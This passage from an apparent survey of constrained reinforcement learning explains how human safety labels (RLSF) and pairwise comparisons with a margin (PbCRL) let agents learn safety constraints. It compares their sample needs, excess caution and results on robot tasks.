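PCSE needed the fewest samples of the six strategies tested on four small grids where 5% of moves were random, though all six reached similar final performance. The baselines included random exploration and a policy rewarded for entropy. The cost curves exclude violations committed during exploration.

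Fewer samples don't necessarily mean fewer violations. A strategy that violates the constraint on 20% of 100,000 steps commits 20,000 violations, while one that violates it on 50% of 50,000 steps commits 25,000.

Both algorithms need the expert's action in every state they visit, so an expert would have to accompany a real machine wherever it goes. The expert could then presumably warn the machine before it stepped onto the bridge.

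### Asking for safety labels

People can also provide new information while the policy trains. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses no demonstrations. In its method, RLSF, an evaluator views a run divided into segments and labels each segment safe or unsafe. A segment counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state.

In each round of training, the policy collects a batch of runs and the evaluator labels some of them. A classifier then learns the cost from all labels so far, and PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy using that cost. To save the evaluator's time, the method shows only runs with enough new states. Each state gets a short binary code, and a state counts as new if no labelled run contains its code. As the policy settles, fewer runs qualify, so the method requests labels less often.

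In a comparison of ways to choose runs, this approach used roughly 1,950 questions on average. It did better than random selection and selection by the classifier's uncertainty, which had a budget of 2,000 questions.

The method has to work out which steps made a segment unsafe. It gives every step the label of its whole segment and trains an ordinary classifier. With enough data, the estimated probability that a step is safe becomes

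safe appearances / (safe appearances + unsafe appearances)

and the learned cost is 1 if this is below one half. A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so its probability is zero and its cost is 1. A safe step can get a cost of 1 too. If each segment is a whole run and 60% of runs contain a violation, the shared starting area has a probability of 0.4 and the classifier forbids it.

Therefore, if the labels are correct and cover every state, and the classifier fits them perfectly, ĉ errs only on the cautious side, and a policy that is within budget under ĉ is also within budget under c\*. A learner with only demonstrations is in a much weaker position, because its errors can go either way.

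Shorter segments reduce the excess caution but require more labels. In their driving tasks, Chirra and colleagues used a label for every step, because an untrained driver was so unsafe that an evaluator would have marked every long segment as unsafe. They also used a label for every step in navigation and pushing tasks with small obstacles. A run of 1,000 steps then requires 1,000 judgements. *TraCeS* (2025) also addresses how to trace a violation to individual steps from labels on whole trajectories.

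On six robot tasks with a hard limit on position or speed, RLSF needed only one label per run, and its policies violated the constraint on just 0.01% to 1.9% of steps. However, the labels came from a script that knew the true cost function. Human evaluators would make mistakes, and each violation they missed would add one wrong label, marking an unsafe step as safe.

Labels can also correct the false prohibitions that further ICRL training tends to reinforce. If the agent enters a safe corridor that no expert used, an evaluator can mark the visit as safe, which lowers the corridor's cost. But the evaluator judges a run only after it ends, so it can't prevent the first crossing of the lion's bridge.

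### Asking for comparisons

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, published in 2026, asks a different question: which of two runs is safer? Each run also gets a label for whether it is safe overall. With Ĉ for a run's total learned cost, the method, PbCRL, models the answer as

P(run 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ(1) − Ĉ(2)))

and the safety label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, where Ĉ = 0.

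Comparisons show which run is worse but not by how much, and the size of the difference affects whether the average cost is within budget. Suppose the true budget is 20, nine runs cost 10 each, and the tenth costs 150 because one collision led to several more. The average is 24, so the policy is over budget. A model could classify all ten runs correctly by scoring each safe run −0.3 and the unsafe one 2. The average score would then be −0.07, which is negative like the safe runs' scores, so the policy would look acceptable.

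PbCRL corrects for this by training the learned costs of unsafe runs to exceed a positive margin δ instead of zero. With δ = 1, the bad run might get a cost of 3 instead of 2, which raises the average to 0.03, just over the limit.

The cost model ĉ first trains on comparisons collected in advance. While the policy trains, the method requests a small batch of new labels every K rounds, retrains ĉ and adjusts δ. If 30% of runs are labeled unsafe but ĉ predicts 20%, the method raises δ. This check uses the current policy's runs, so it can detect a policy that exploits a weakness in ĉ.

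The table gives the true cost per episode, then the reward. "Plain comparisons" is a standard preference model without the margin.

| Task and budget | True cost known | PbCRL | RLSF | Plain comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 8.2 / 5.8 | 27.0 / 24.3 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 / 4.8 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 20.1 / 1.1 | 41.9 / 4.1 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 4.3 / −2.0 | 50.8 / 9.0 |

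PbCRL stayed within the budget on average and earned nearly as much reward as a learner given the true cost on two of the three tasks. RLSF was far too cautious in this comparison. In its own paper, it earned a reward of about 24 on navigation tasks with a budget of 40 and a label for every step, so its results probably depend heavily on the budget and segment length.

Labels collected during training reduced the cost from 22.7 to 18.5 on Goal and from 37.5 to 34.9 on Push. Without them, both costs were over budget. This is direct evidence that a learned constraint can improve while a policy trains under it, although PbCRL assumes the labels are correct and allows violations within the budget.

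### What each route requires

| Route | Where the evidence of danger comes from | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ICRL | New runs in a simulator | Many rounds of policy training |
| ICSDICE | Recorded runs, some of them unsafe | Enough records near each hazard |
| Counterfactual KKT | Imagined runs | A model that holds up beyond the demonstrations, and a near-optimal expert |
| BEAR and PCSE | New runs, chosen to reduce uncertainty | The expert's action in every visited state |
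| RLSF | Labels on new runs | An evaluator throughout training |
| PbCRL | Comparisons and labels on old and new runs | An initial dataset, then occasional labels |

With a good simulator, the choice of method depends mostly on computing time and human effort. RLSF and PbCRL then have an advantage, because their labels can correct a constraint that is too strict as well as one that is too loose.

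If no simulator is available, counterfactual KKT is the only one of these methods that can learn a constraint without anyone having broken it. However, it cannot detect its own mistakes before a policy acts on them. An evaluator could help by labelling the imagined runs and flagging the lion on a proposed route before an accident happened. This would work only if the model's predictions were realistic enough to judge and the evaluator knew about the lion.
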